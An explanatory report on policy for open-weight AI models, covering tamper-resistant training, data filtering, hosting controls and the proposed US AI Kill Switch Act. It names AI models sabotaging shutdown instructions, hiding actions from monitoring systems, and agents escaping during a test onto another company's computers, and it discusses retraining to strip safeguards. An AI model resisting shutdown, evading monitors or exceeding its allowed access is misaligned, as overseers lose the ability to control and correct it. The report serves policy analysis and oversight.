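Tamper-resistant training is meant to reduce the harm people can do with a substitute by making its safeguards harder to remove, but it does not yet work well. Inventors of these methods often report that a model resists harmful retraining on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers tested the methods, the best result Casper and colleagues knew of was resistance to several hundred training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Stronger protection also tends to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

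Few developers check how well their safeguards would survive tampering. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it before release as an attacker might.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In one study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. Filtering limits what a model knows, but the model may still be able to use dangerous information it receives later. Researchers have also tried to confine particular abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the published version. Amodei considers this kind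 of research promising, but Tse and colleagues note that it has worked only at small scale so far.

Controls at hosting services would make switching harder. Most people can run the largest open models only through a hosting company, which can check customers' identities, monitor their use and close accounts. Sites that offer weights for download have less control. Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break its rules, according to Casper and colleagues, and usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version of a model. These controls are therefore more likely to stop a lone fraudster than a well-funded group with its own hardware.

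All these measures face the weakest-link problem. If Z.ai and Meta filter their training data but one equally capable rival does not, attackers can use the rival's model and lose very little. A developer that takes these precautions can reply that its model at least doesn't add to the danger. If enough developers did the same, attackers would have to rely on older models, which would become less useful as defences improved. But that would take time, and a single careless release of a strong new model would undo much of the progress.

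### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill before the US Congress would make some developers keep an off switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

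The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version.

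The department could order a shutdown after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended behaviour would also count if it killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but asking the department would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

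Most of these incidents involve a model's own behaviour, the kind of problem for which an off switch is most useful even when comparable open models exist. A jailbreak like the one that led to the June suspension would probably not qualify by itself. Lieu's bill would give the government a clearer procedure for shutting down a model that has gone wrong, but not much new power over one that criminals are misusing.

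The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and the computing power used to develop the model must be worth more than $100 million. These conditions seem to exclude a company that only publishes weights for download. They could also exclude a capable model trained cheaply, for instance by distillation. Lieu has mainly described the bill as a response to closed models. In August he said Congress had to pass it that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

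The bill could still affect open models that run on someone else's service. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting Kimi K3 might have to be able to shut down its own copies, though not a copy on a criminal's computer. The bill is less clear about a company such as Meta, which offers its own AI services and also publishes weights. It would require the company to be able to "shut down such technology" but does not say whether this includes copies that other people have downloaded. If it did, companies covered by the bill could not legally publish the weights of a model above the threshold.

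The department would have to settle such questions when it updated the definitions, first within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider how companies make their weights available, but the U.S. House of Representatives text does not specify whether publishing weights should bring a company under stricter rules or exempt it.

The bill may also miss some of the systems for which an off switch matters most. Its rules apply only when a company offers the technology to others and earns money from it, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Lawyers could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's computers. The published draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the break-in, so its drafters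 probably did not have this case in mind.

According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice expects developers of open models that pose systemic risks to test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Someone who significantly changes a downloaded model can take on a provider's responsibilities for the new version. Regulators can then hold someone responsible for the modified model, but the original developer still can't switch it off.
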